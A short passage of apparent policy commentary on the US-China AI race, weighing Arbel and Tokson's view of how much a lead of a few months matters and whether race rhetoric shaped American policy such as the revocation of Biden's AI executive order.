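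Chinese companies' efforts to copy American models show that they are trying to keep up, whatever their government intends. Arbel and Tokson may also underestimate how much a lead of a few months can matter. Whoever has the only model as good at hacking as Mythos can do a lot of damage before anyone else has one. A lead could also last longer than they expect if it depends on chip factories, which are hard to copy, or if AI greatly speeds up AI research. They agree that advanced chipmaking machines are hard to copy, but expect hardware and electricity to limit how much AI can speed up research.

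It is hard to tell how much talk of a race with China has changed American policy. Trump promised before the 2024 election to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and his party objected to it as a burden on innovation and for ideological reasons, so he would probably have revoked it even if China had been years behind. American AI companies would also still be racing each other if that talk stopped.
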